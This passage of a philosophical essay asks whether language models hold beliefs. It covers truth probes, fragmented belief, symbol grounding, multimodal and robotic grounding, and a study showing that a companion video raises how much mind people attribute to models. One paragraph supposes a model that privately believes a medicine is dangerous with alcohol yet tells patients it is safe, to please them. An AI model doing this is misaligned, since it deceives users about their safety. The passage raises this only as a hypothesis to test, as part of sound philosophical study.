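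Lampinen and colleagues reportedly found a truth direction that depends on the character the network is playing. A probe that follows such a direction detects what the character takes to be true. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained seems to differ, because it favoured the truth even when the character rejected it. A network could contain both kinds of signal. "The model believes that the earth is round" could then be true of the network and false of the character, so a researcher who reports only what "the model" believes doesn't specify which of the two the probe measured.

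### Yes to one prompt and no to another

Models sometimes affirm a claim under one prompt and deny it under another, even when the character stays the same. People can be similarly inconsistent. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo discuss someone who can't think of an English word ending in "mt" but agrees at once that "dreamt" is one. They conclude that to explain what a person does, we need something like a table of which information is available for which purpose, rather than a single list of beliefs. Philosophers call such a mind fragmented. Explaining the behavior of the model that researchers edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would also require such a table, with one row for planning trips and another for naming Rome's towers.

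A table could describe anything that gives answers, including a coin tossed before each reply, so it is informative only if it has far fewer rows than there are prompts. Suppose two models each answer 20 questions, ten from patients and ten from pharmacists, about whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol. Both say "yes" ten times. One says "yes" to every patient and "no" to every pharmacist, so two rows describe its answers. The other says "yes" to five people in each group and changes its answer when someone moves a comma. Its table would need a row for almost every prompt, and it would be hard to find any belief about the medicine in it.

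The tidier model might have fragmented beliefs, or it might believe the medicine is dangerous and be telling patients what they want to hear. A researcher could check whether its other advice to patients fits its answer, for example whether it leaves wine in a meal plan. A patient could also mention that she is a pharmacist, which should make both fragments relevant. A person who notices that two of their beliefs conflict will usually give one up. If the model then kept to one answer for the rest of the conversation, that would be evidence of fragmented belief. If it kept switching with the wording of each question, there would be little reason to attribute even fragmented belief.

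An interpretivist could accept the two-row table as long as it predicts the model's output, but the intrinsic account also requires the network to store two answers.

### Contact with the world

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller apply it to language models by imagining a very intelligent octopus that listens in on the cable between two islands until it can imitate one of the islanders. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller think the octopus won't understand the catapult or be able to predict how it works, because it has never seen anything on land, and that a model trained only on text would have the same problem.

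Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model's connection to the world can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this text affects the model's activations. A representation also doesn't have to be an effect of what it represents. A barometer can represent a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. A capable enough model could also form hypotheses about what produced its text, as scientists do about things too small to see. Goldstein and Levinstein admit there is little direct evidence of this so far, and they have no firm view about the octopus.

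Indirect causes help explain what a representation is about. A photograph of an identical twin shows her rather than her sister because she was in front of the camera, even though it looks like both. Similarly, a model's representation could be about Paris because the model was trained on text that people wrote about Paris. But the octopus might represent the catapult and still know almost nothing about it. Many people believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia only because they have heard or read it, but unlike the octopus, they have usually seen some other city.

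The assumption that a model has only text does not hold for models that accept images. Goldstein and Levinstein note that some models process pictures and words in a shared space, so a picture of a cat and the word "cat" can have related representations. This goes further than the finding that a text-only model's representations of colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, because pictures can show particular things. If a user writes that her mug is empty but attaches a photograph of it full of coffee, a model that points this out has used evidence about that mug to reject what she told it. Images also help an interpreter, because the interpreter and the model can refer to the same scene.

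A user still chooses which photograph to send, and it may be old or fake. A robot has closer contact with its surroundings. Goldstein and Levinstein mention PaLM-E, which connects a language model to a robotic limb that can find a bag of crisps on a counter and pick it up. If such a robot reaches for the bag and misses, it can get evidence of its mistake without anyone reporting it. Someone who thinks belief requires this kind of correction should therefore be more willing to attribute beliefs to the robot than to a text-only model, even if both store the same answers to general questions in their weights.

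### When a video changes what people attribute

On the relational account, the comparison also depends on the people who interpret the model. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested how easily people's interpretations change. In November 2024 they assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The videos explained how language models predict words, showed what people can use them for, or presented them as companions that might connect with people. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

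| Type of capacity | After the companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. They found it again in August 2025 with 604 new participants, who also answered factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. The videos made little difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was 74% to 77% of the time in every group. People who had watched the video about predicting words were warier only when Theta contradicted itself. They agreed with 57% of those answers, compared with 62% among all participants.

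The videos didn't change any language model, so Dennett could say that they changed people's opinions but not the patterns in the models' behaviour that make those opinions right or wrong. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether people who watched the companion video became better at predicting what models do, though this would be useful to know.

The result is more awkward for Curry, whose account requires an actual attributor. He can reply that Brown and Jones knew everything about how Ella would behave, whereas someone who has watched a short video knows very little about language models and could be wrong about a model's dispositions. Experience seems to reduce the effect. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta's answers gave an average cognitive rating of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who hadn't.

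But suppose that two groups knew all of a model's dispositions and disagreed about its beliefs only because they had seen different advertisements. Curry would apparently have to say that the model had a belief for one group and not for the other. A company could then give a model beliefs through advertising alone. Relationalists about colour accept something similar when they say that a grey coat is blue for customers under a shop's lights. But customers still want to know how the coat will look outdoors. Someone relying on a model would likewise want to know what it will do, which the advertisement doesn't help them predict.

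### Minimal cognitive agents

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* proposes that language models may be minimal cognitive agents, which have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. It argues that people apply some mental concepts mainly on the basis of what a system does, while others, such as nausea, depend on particular mechanisms in the body. Belief is closer to the first kind. Insects and vertebrates detect light with different types of cell, but a general study of vision includes both. Similarly, people and models might share a general kind of belief even if models don't follow the psychological laws of human belief, such as people's discomfort at evidence against their views.

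On this proposal, states can be more or less like beliefs in several respects, including how they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other beliefs in reasoning, and how much feeling goes with them. Some human states are hard to classify. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often don't work out who did this or why. The philosopher Andy Egan has suggested that such delusions are halfway between belief and imagining. A model's state about the capital of France might combine with other information better than a delusion does, but involve no feeling. A chess computer's states would be much less like beliefs, because they are useful only for chess.

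If we grade a state on how closely it resembles belief in several respects, each difference between models and people can count without deciding the matter alone. A state that lasts for only one conversation, for example, can still respond to evidence during that conversation. But two people could agree on a state's score in every respect and still disagree about whether the total is enough for belief. They would also need to agree on whether they were grading the network, the character or the conversation.

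People already apply words like "belief" to models "widely and productively", and the proposal treats this as a reason to look for a shared kind of belief. Wide use is weak evidence, because Chen and colleagues found that a five-minute video can increase how much of a mind people attribute to the same systems. It is more persuasive that the use is productive. If attributing a belief to a model helps people predict what it will do in new situations, that success supports the attribution independently of how anyone presented the model.
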